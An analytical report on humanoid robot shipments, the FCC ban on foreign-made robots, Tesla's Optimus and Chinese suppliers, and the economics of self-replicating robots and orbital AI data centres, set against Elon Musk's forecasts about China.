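The counts for 2026 differ even more. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three, from the research firms Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global and from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry committee's report, which gives a fourth. Counterpoint's nine-month total is from *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Vedomosti, 2026).

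| Period | Counted by | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 worldwide |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 worldwide |
| January–June 2026 | Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| January–June 2026 | Chinese industry committee | over 40,000 by Chinese companies |
| January–September 2026 | Counterpoint | over 38,000 worldwide |

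Counterpoint's figures are probably a safer guide than those from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. Counterpoint's figures show shipments growing roughly fourfold in a year. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43.1% of Counterpoint's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that AgiBot and Unitree together hold about three quarters of the market, which implies that Unitree shipped about 7,000.

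Musk replied "For now" to a claim that China ships about 90% of the world's humanoid robots. The claim fits the 2025 figures. The three largest Chinese companies account for 80% of Omdia's total and the three American ones for 3.5%, so China's share is between 80% and 96.5%, depending on who made the rest. ChinaTechNews' *FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China's Dominance in Market* (2026) cites analysts who put it at 85%.

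Chinese makers' share of global humanoid robot shipments was higher in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts it above 97%, and the industry committee also arrived at 97%. Companies outside China shipped about 600 to 1,200 humanoids in those six months, depending on which estimate of total shipments is right.

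### What the robots do

Most humanoids don't yet do the kind of work that Musk wants from Optimus. According to a report by a Chinese government research academy, which Leitech cites, 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots. Most of the others went to entertainment, commercial displays, research and teaching.

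Not all humanoid robots in factories are doing commercial work. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes manufacturers putting them on trial production lines. The industry committee's report cited the shipment figure as evidence that humanoids had moved from small trials to routine use, but that figure also includes robots used for entertainment, such as dancing at shopping centres.

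The few published results from real workplaces come from the companies themselves:

- Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. That is 72 parts an hour, all in one repetitive task.
- Agility said the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia.
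- UBTech told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

UBTech's figure is less discouraging if robots can work long hours. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift (0.4 × 20 = 8). This is why Musk expects humanoids to start with jobs that run around the clock. But the calculation holds only if the robot rarely breaks down and nobody has to supervise it, and none of these companies has published enough to check either assumption. Musk thought the third version of Optimus could do "maybe" 10% to 20% of the work that people do in Tesla's factories.

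### Cheap humanoids and Optimus

Patel asked how Tesla could match Unitree's prices of $6,000 and $13,000. Musk replied that Optimus is a different product, a tall robot that must carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating and be at least as dexterous as a human.

| | Unitree R1 | Unitree G1 | Optimus (as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $6,000 | about $13,500 | none announced |
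| Height | 1.2 m | 1.3 m | 1.8 m |
| Hands | no working fingers | three-fingered hands cost extra | 22 degrees of freedom each |
| Typical use | education, entertainment | research, entertainment | factory work |

The turning force on a robot's shoulder rises with both the weight it holds and the length of its arm. Ignoring the weight of the arm, a robot holding 10 kilograms with a 60-centimetre arm needs 7.5 times the turning force of one holding 2 kilograms with a 40-centimetre arm. It therefore needs larger motors, stronger gears and a bigger battery, all of which add weight that the legs have to carry.

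Musk's comparison is fair for Unitree's two cheap models, but the company also makes a full-size humanoid, the H2, which is about as tall as Optimus. The G1's low price has also given Unitree an advantage over Tesla. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that American researchers and startups "overwhelmingly rely" on Unitree robots because no one else sells a humanoid that they can freely program. Many of the people improving humanoid software therefore work on Chinese machines.

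Musk told investors in January that Tesla would stay ahead of Chinese companies in its robot's intelligence, dexterity and especially its hand, EVMagz reported. This is still a forecast, since Tesla hasn't let outsiders test the third version of the robot. Musk has called the Iron robot, made by the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, "not bad".

### Profits and the risk of a bubble

The Chinese government has warned of a bubble. In November 2025 a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and that very similar products could flood the market. According to Leitech, Huang Hongsheng, founder of the electronics company Skyworth, said that none of the hundreds of robot companies makes a profit and that their apparent success reflects investors' hopes.

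At least one Chinese maker of humanoid robots is profitable. Unitree earned 387 million yuan (about $57 million) on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times. Its 21% margin is far better than that of Chinese solar companies or most carmakers, though Unitree also sells robot dogs, so the figures aren't for humanoids alone. UBTech, by contrast, lost more than a billion yuan in 2024. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped.

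If the bubble bursts, many Chinese makers will close, but China could still lead in output, as it did after the earlier shake-out in solar. A collapse could do more damage to the suppliers of motors and gears, which have built factories for a market that may take years to develop.

### Where Optimus stands

Tesla has missed its production targets for Optimus by a wide margin. In January 2025 Musk said the company's internal plan was to build 10,000 that year, though he thought several thousand was more likely. *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025) quotes his prediction that "things are really going to go ballistic next year". Omdia counted about 150 Optimus robots for 2025. In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla's factories weren't yet using Optimus in any material way.

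Tesla's target for 2026 was 50,000 to 100,000 robots, which Leitech in October called essentially impossible. Tesla started making humanoids at its factory in Fremont, California, that month, according to 凤凰网. It plans for the line to eventually make a million a year and has begun building a larger robot factory in Austin. But Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Tesla still reports no revenue from Optimus, and that Musk didn't promise a million robots in 2027. The first robots will go to the Optimus Academy and Tesla's own factories.

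Musk's latest date for useful robots at scale is around the fourth quarter of 2027. If Tesla meets it and makes 1,000 robots that quarter, output would have to double eight times to reach 250,000 a quarter, or a million a year. Doubling every quarter would get Tesla there at the end of 2029. Doubling every six months, roughly how fast worldwide humanoid shipments have been growing, would get it there at the end of 2031, after the February 2031 deadline proposed earlier for testing Musk's forecast.

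Other American companies are no closer to making robots in large numbers. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that it would build a factory in the United States able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. AgiBot had already made 20,000 by September 2026. So Musk appears to have been right when he said in December that every rival able to manufacture at scale is Chinese, but the evidence so far suggests that Tesla can't do so either.

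### "No supply chain" and the Chinese suppliers

Musk told Patel and Collison that there is "no supply chain" for Optimus and that Tesla can't pick its parts from a catalogue "at any price". But in September 2026 Tesla inspected the factories of three Chinese suppliers, Tuopu, Sanhua and Joyson, according to the Chinese news site The Paper, which Leitech cites. Some have already received orders. Leitech expects Tuopu to make actuators and parts of the hand, Sanhua to make joints, and Joyson to supply control electronics and possibly hands and electronic skin.

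Both accounts can be true, because a company may be able to make a part to Tesla's design even if no catalogue lists it. Musk said roughly this in December, 凤凰网 reported, explaining that Tesla must either make the new parts itself or find suppliers and help them build production lines. The companies best prepared to supply such parts are often Chinese, because they already mass-produce motors, gears and precision parts for electric cars. Tuopu, for instance, has long supplied chassis parts to Tesla.

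The orders are harder to reconcile with Musk's larger argument that Optimus will make up for America's weakness in manufacturing. If Tesla needs Chinese companies to build the robot, China gains from every Optimus sold and could withhold parts to delay production, which its rare-earth controls have already delayed. Sanhua and Tuopu plan to make some of the parts in Mexico, which would reduce tariffs and shipping costs but leave the expertise with Chinese companies.

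Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an earlier version of Tesla's Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The estimate is rough because Tesla doesn't publish its costs and has since redesigned the robot. Musk forecasts a cost of $20,000 to $25,000 per robot once Tesla makes a million a year, according to WordSpike. 凤凰网 reports that the cost is now approaching the cost Tesla expects for its Cybercab, a driverless car that sells for $29,990. Reaching such figures without Chinese suppliers would take a much larger American parts industry than exists today.

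### The American ban on foreign-made humanoids

On 28 July 2026 the United States effectively banned new models of foreign-made humanoid robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost any device that emits radio signals before a company can import, advertise or sell it. The commission keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it cannot authorise because national security agencies consider it too dangerous. The FCC's notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), adds "all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to that list, except those the Defense Department exempts.

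The agencies gave two reasons: relying on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy if supplies stopped, and foreign governments could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. According to the accompanying fact sheet, FCC (2026), the rule affects only new models. People can keep the robots they own, shops can go on selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and the rule does not restrict what federal agencies buy. The House of Representatives has separately put a provision on humanoids from foreign adversaries into its annual defence bill, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

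The rule covers far more than humanoids. The law firm Sidley explains in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that it applies to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, work at a distance from their operator and have sensors, software and a data connection. These include robot dogs, delivery robots and many household robots. The rule excludes fixed industrial arms, so American factories can still buy those from Japan and Europe.

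#### When an American robot counts as foreign

The definition of "foreign-produced" could cause serious trouble for American companies. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A humanoid with $50,000 of components would therefore qualify as domestic only if less than $17,500 of that went on foreign parts, or less than $12,500 from 2029.

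Optimus might fail this test. Actuators are usually among the most expensive parts of a humanoid, and those that Tuopu makes in Mexico would count as foreign even though Tesla assembles the robot in California. Tesla makes many parts itself, so Optimus may still pass. If it doesn't, it will need an exemption from the Department of War. Applications are due by 1 January 2028, and applicants must also submit plans to invest and hire in the United States.

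Alden, who supports the ban, concedes that American companies may find the 65% requirement very difficult to meet at first. He wants the Department of War to exempt companies that assemble robots in America, buy from allied suppliers and have a credible plan to switch to domestic parts. He argues that without the ban, no American company would invest in a cheap, programmable humanoid while competing with subsidised Chinese ones. This is a reasonable case for protecting a young industry, and it is stronger for humanoids than for cars because few Americans depend on Chinese humanoids yet.

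Researchers and investors have criticised the rule because so many laboratories use Unitree robots. The immediate effect on laboratories should be small, because companies can still sell the G1, and a laboratory or company can import up to 4,000 robots of each new model for testing and development. But the FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40. Companies also can't change the hardware of an authorised robot without a waiver. The FCC granted the first one in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

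#### China's response and other markets

The Chinese government responded by calling its robots a benefit to the world rather than a threat, ChinaTechNews reported. The government had also objected when the Pentagon classified Unitree as a company with ties to the Chinese military, but neither objection has changed the American rule.

The ban is unlikely to slow Chinese companies much, because most of their customers are in China. Like the American tariff on electric cars, it protects American companies at home without making their products cheaper abroad. It also limits Tesla, whose president for China said in April that the Shanghai factory could eventually build humanoids, according to *China’s EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* (Ren, 2026). Building them there would give Tesla the suppliers it needs, but it couldn't sell new Shanghai-built models in the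 United States without an exemption. BYD plans to sell robots through its car dealers around the world, and the ban doesn't stop it from doing so outside the United States.

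## The breakthroughs Musk says could change the outcome

America is unlikely to achieve either of Musk's main breakthroughs, robots that build robots and AI data centres in orbit, on the scale he describes by February 2031. A robot workforce that builds itself could double every year or two, but only once robots can do nearly all the work in their own supply chain. China would also start with far more robots. Orbital data centres could become competitive on cost around 2030, and China would find them harder to copy, but they would relieve the shortage of power and not the shortage of chips.

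### How the recursive loop would work

An ordinary factory adds about the same number of products every year. In Musk's "recursive loop", a factory's robots go to work making more robots, so a larger stock grows faster. In the simplest version,

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 + b − d),

where b is the number of robots that each robot builds in a year and d is the share of the stock that wears out. The stock doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + b − d) years.

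Suppose Tesla starts with 10,000 robots, the smallest number Musk proposed for his Optimus Academy. Each builds 1.2 robots a year, and Tesla scraps a fifth of the stock annually. The stock then doubles every year and passes 10 million after ten years. If each robot builds only 0.6 a year, the stock doubles every 2.1 years and reaches about 290,000 after ten. At 0.2, the new robots only replace the scrapped ones. If robots didn't build robots and Tesla made a steady 12,000 a year, it would never have more than 60,000 in use, because at that point it would scrap as many as it made.

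A single part that the robots can't make is enough to stop the growth. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids, even if no other industry buys any. Here is the same example with that cap:

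| Years from start | Robots in use, no cap | Robots in use, at most 500,000 built a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 6 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 8 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 15 | 328 million | 2.3 million |

The capped stock follows an S-curve like the one Musk expects for Optimus production. It can't exceed 2.5 million robots, because at that size, scrapping a fifth of them each year removes 500,000, the most that can be added in a year.

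Gear supply would limit robot production less over time. Reducers need micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision of chips, and factories can make reducers without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think supply could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand for robots surged. But they assumed a fairly simple humanoid. If most companies adopted hands as complex as Optimus's, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots.

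### How quickly the loop could double production

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and the buildings and equipment each one needs. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together by reinvesting what they make. With 2017 production methods, output doubles about once a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 20 months.

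Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace labour worth $30 an hour, which would pay for the robot in six weeks and for almost nine more within a year. The economy still takes a year to double because it also has to build more power plants, steelworks and machine tools, and these limit its growth, rather than robots. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Musk's loop would run into the same limits on energy and refining that he wants it to remove, although it could eventually overcome them.

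Binder's calculation assumes AI can do all human work, but Musk thought the third version of Optimus might do 10% to 20% of the work in a Tesla factory. If robots do a share f of the work and people must do the rest, the same number of people can produce 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much. At 20%, output can rise by only a quarter before the factory needs more people. In Binder's own example, robots do 95% of the work and output can grow 20-fold. The loop therefore contributes little until robots can do nearly everything, including making parts and repairing machines.

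Past surges in demand also suggest how fast production could grow. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Even with wartime urgency, America took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. If robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to cause a similar surge, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The threshold proposed earlier for an American breakthrough was ten million a year by February 2031, so America alone would have to match the top of their plausible range for the whole world.

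### Patel's objection: the loop favours China

Patel objected that China would get the robot workforce first, which "just keeps that exponential going". He also said Tesla would need the robots' help to make its first million of them.

The mathematics of the loop supports the first point. Chinese companies shipped about 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 32 for every one made elsewhere. That is a lead of five doublings. If both countries' stocks double every year, the ratio never changes and America stays five years behind. To catch up, America must double faster, and the time it needs is

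years to catch up = 5 ÷ (American doublings per year − Chinese doublings per year).

If China doubles every twelve months, America catches up in 15 years by doubling every nine months, or in five years by doubling every six.

Musk replied that the loop of robots building robots could close quickly and with a small number of robots. Starting small is possible but slow. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings, so Tesla would have to double its stock every six months to get there in five years. Humanoid production has recently grown at about that pace, but Denain and Rivière call the trend "probably anomalous", because it began from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. They also expect the loop to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots, which contradicts Musk.

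Patel's second point is easier to answer. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories assembling 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. Together, those workers would equal at most 1.3% of America's manufacturing workforce. Parts suppliers would need many more people, but America could assemble its first million robots without robot labour.

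#### What would have to be true for America to gain more

America's best hope is that China's current lead is in the wrong kind of robot. The loop starts only when robots can do factory work, and many of China's humanoids are small and have no working fingers. An American company that developed capable hands and software first could start multiplying its robots while China was still redesigning its own. In an economy that doubles yearly, as Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the output. But two years would not make up for a 32-fold difference in production if Chinese companies could then copy the design and build it in factories they already had.

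America would also need to build factories faster. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when the builder hurries, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take only 6 to 10 months, so it makes sense for Tesla to start at its Fremont car factory. America would need gears and motors from outside China too, because otherwise Chinese suppliers would decide how fast its robot workforce grew.

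Robots can help America catch up in relative terms even if China makes more of them. China has 122 million manufacturing workers, 9.5 times as many as America's 12.8 million. If America added 100 million robots and China 200 million, each as productive as one worker, China's combined workforce of people and robots would be 2.9 times as large as America's. The ratio falls as long as China adds fewer than 9.5 robots for each American one. So Musk could be right that America has a better chance "on the robot front" than with people alone, even if China ends up with the larger industry.

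China may also have a political advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to build human-level AI. They expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. That phase would also favour China, which has many more factory workers.

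### Musk's case for putting AI in orbit

Musk's other breakthrough is solar-powered data centres in orbit, which would avoid the power shortage he predicts on the ground. He told Patel and Collison that a solar panel produces about five times as much energy in space, where there is no night, weather or atmosphere. The data centres would need no batteries or local permits, and their panels could be cheaper because they wouldn't need heavy glass and frames to survive storms.

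The fivefold figure is reasonable. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. On the ground, a panel receives up to about 1,000 watts per square metre at noon, but at a sunny site it averages a quarter of that over the year, so orbit provides 5.4 times as much sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a range of three to five for a good site.

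On this basis Musk predicted that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 30 to 36 months, or between August 2028 and February 2029. Patel estimated that launching 100 gigawatts of AI a year would take 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or one every 53 minutes. Musk agreed and said 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each flew again after about 30 hours. Thirty ships would make 8,760 flights a year, slightly fewer than needed, but he said SpaceX would build more.

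His figure of 100 kilowatts of AI per ton, or 10 tonnes per megawatt, looks too optimistic. *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) estimates 41.4 tonnes per megawatt of useful computing power, with a range of 21 to 78. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 flights carry about 4 gigawatts, which is 41 tonnes per megawatt if each flight carries 150 tonnes. If these estimates are right, a million tons a year would add about 25 gigawatts of AI capacity, a quarter of what Musk expects.

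### What orbital computing would cost

The cost comparison depends mostly on the price of launch. Forethought puts that price at about $1,500 a kilogram today and assumes a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly each time. If SpaceX can use each Starship ten times, a flight costs $14 million, or $93 a kilogram for a 150-tonne load. With 25 uses and cheaper maintenance, the cost falls to about $51 a kilogram.

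Forethought used launch costs in this range to compare one gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit over five years. Every scenario includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own power with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
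| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Space could become the cheapest place for AI, but "by far" is very hard to justify. The cheapest orbital case, which also assumes much lighter equipment, saves only 18% compared with the cheapest option on the ground. Chips cost the same in either place, so even if launches, panels and cooling were free, the saving would be only 30%.

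Other estimates are less favourable. The space engineer Andrew McCalip puts the cost of a gigawatt in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, an article reposted by Space4Peace. That implies about $14 billion on the ground, which is less than Forethought allows for chips alone, so McCalip's comparison probably leaves out chips. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both figures reduces the ratio to about 1.7. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today and will still cost about 1.5 times as much after another decade of improvement.

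Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years of early 2026 if Starship stays on schedule, so Musk's date would be close to its most optimistic case. But it doubts they will provide a meaningful share of computing power before 2030. The consultancy Bain & Company thinks they could begin to scale in the early 2030s.

### Heat, repairs and chips

A satellite can cool its chips by radiating heat, although people often assume that computing in space is impossible without air to carry the heat away. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. Musk said that running chips 20% hotter on that scale would halve the mass of the radiators, which is correct, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07. Forethought thinks lightweight carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for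 those of the International Space Station, and would account for only 2% to 5% of total cost. But nobody has deployed such radiators at this scale. They would also weigh 2.8 to 5.9 tonnes per megawatt, a large part of Musk's 10 tonnes, which must also cover the panels, chips and frame.

Repairs are a more serious problem. Technicians on the ground replace failed chips, but a chip that fails in orbit cannot be replaced, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Musk expects to find most faulty chips by running them on the ground before launch. Even so, Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing power each year, which leaves 62% after five years. Links between satellites are also slower than cables inside a building, so early orbital data centres would probably run finished models and leave most training on the ground.

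Chips are the hardest problem for Musk's timetable, and he said they become the limiting factor "once you can get to space". He calculates that 100 gigawatts a year would require 100 million large chips running at a kilowatt each. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia made 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, though some of those contain more than one large piece of silicon. Chipmakers cut chips from silicon wafers, and at 50 good chips per wafer, 100 million would take about 170,000 wafers a month. Patel and Musk spoke of a million or more wafers a month, which is far more than the processors alone would need, though memory would add a great deal.

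### Progress by December 2026

By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times. SpaceX had caught some boosters, the lower stage, in the launch tower's arms and flown one of them twice. It had not yet caught or reflown the upper stage, whose heat shield Musk called the "biggest remaining problem". The company aimed to finish development by late 2026. Forethought estimates that without a reusable upper stage, launch would still cost about $228 a kilogram, which is too expensive for orbital data centres to compete.

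Companies have tested only small amounts of computing in orbit. The start-up Starcloud ran a demonstration in 2025, and Google plans to launch prototypes in 2027 under its Project Suncatcher. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a computing module built for space. SpaceX has applied to the FCC for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, but the application gives little indication of when it could launch them. xAI's head of compute has reportedly bet his counterpart at Anthropic that 1% of the world's computing power will be in orbit by 2028.

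TeraFab is Musk's answer to the chip shortage. Tesla and SpaceX plan to build it in Grimes County, Texas, where they would make processors and memory and package them together. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla broke ground on a smaller research plant in Austin in April 2026 and expects to start installing equipment there in the first half of 2027. If all goes well, TeraFab will produce test chips in June 2027 and reach volume production at the end of 2028.

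That would be extremely fast, since Musk told Patel that established chipmakers need five years to go from starting a factory to volume production. He also said he had never built a chip factory and admitted that "we could just flounder in failure". TeraFab will initially have to compete with existing chipmakers for machines from ASML and a few other suppliers. Even if it stays on schedule, it would reach volume production in the middle of the period when Musk expects orbit to become the cheapest location, and it could hardly have supplied a large orbital fleet by then.

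Musk said in February that Tesla and SpaceX were both working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. In December Tesla still described 100 gigawatts of American capacity as a target. China made 201 gigawatts of panels in the first half of 2026, so one 100-gigawatt programme would be about a quarter the size of China's industry. Each year's panels could power nearly 100 gigawatts of satellites in orbit, or supply about 25 gigawatts on average on the ground.

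Musk's most ambitious idea is an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, which would send AI satellites into space at 2.5 kilometres a second. Factories there would make the solar cells and radiators from lunar silicon and aluminium, and rockets would bring the chips from Earth. He gave no date. The plan depends on cheap launches and capable robots, so it can't change the outcome if those come late.

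### How well Musk predicts dates

Musk says he sets deadlines he expects to miss half the time, according to Zvi. His record on public forecasts looks worse than that.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | By December 2026 Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida |
| September 2019: Starship reaches orbit within about six months | The first full-rocket launch came in April 2023 and failed |
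| January 2025: probably several thousand Optimus robots that year | About 150 |
| January 2026: Europe and China approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February | Finland and Italy approved it late in the year; Musk still hoped for EU-wide and Chinese approval in December |
| February 2026: AI chips pile up without power towards the end of the year | They hadn't by early December |
| February 2026: AI can do anything a person can do with a computer by the end of the year | Binder wrote in August that AI was "not close" to human-level general ability |
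| February 2026: Tesla's AI5 chip enters production around the second quarter of 2027 | Still on schedule in December 2026 |

These predictions aren't a random sample, and big promises attract more attention when they fail. Several of the misses also came at least partly true later. Tesla now runs robotaxis, and SpaceX catches boosters. 每经网 reports that in May 2026 Tesla listed China among the markets for its driver-assistance software, although a wider release there remained uncertain. Musk is therefore better at predicting what his companies will try to build than when it will work on a large scale.

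Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave his orbital forecast a 19% chance in February. That seems about right, or slightly high, because the forecast depends heavily on a reusable upper stage that SpaceX had not yet demonstrated. A three-year delay would move the date from February 2029 to February 2032, a year after the deadline proposed for testing his forecast about China.

### Could China copy either breakthrough?

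China could copy self-building robots quickly. It already has most of the suppliers and assembles most of the world's humanoids, and its AI models are only months behind America's. An American company could keep its designs secret for a while, but it would have to put robots into customers' factories, where competitors could study them. Binder argues that almost any country could build an automated economy and that the profits would make it hard to resist. China would have an even stronger reason to build one because its workforce is shrinking.

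Cheap launches would be much harder to copy. According to Forethought, China's closest equivalent to Starship, the Long March 9, should carry 150 tonnes to orbit and will probably first fly between 2030 and 2033. Cheap, frequent reuse could take longer, so Chinese companies might be unable to match SpaceX's prices for several years.

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. Its computing power is tiny, but the project shows that China can build the satellites and would mainly need a cheaper way to launch them.

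China has less reason than America to hurry to build data centres in orbit, because it is short of advanced chips rather than electricity, and chips would be just as scarce in space. Orbital data centres could preserve America's lead in AI if the supply of power on the ground became the main constraint, but they would not help America build cheaper cars or more robots.
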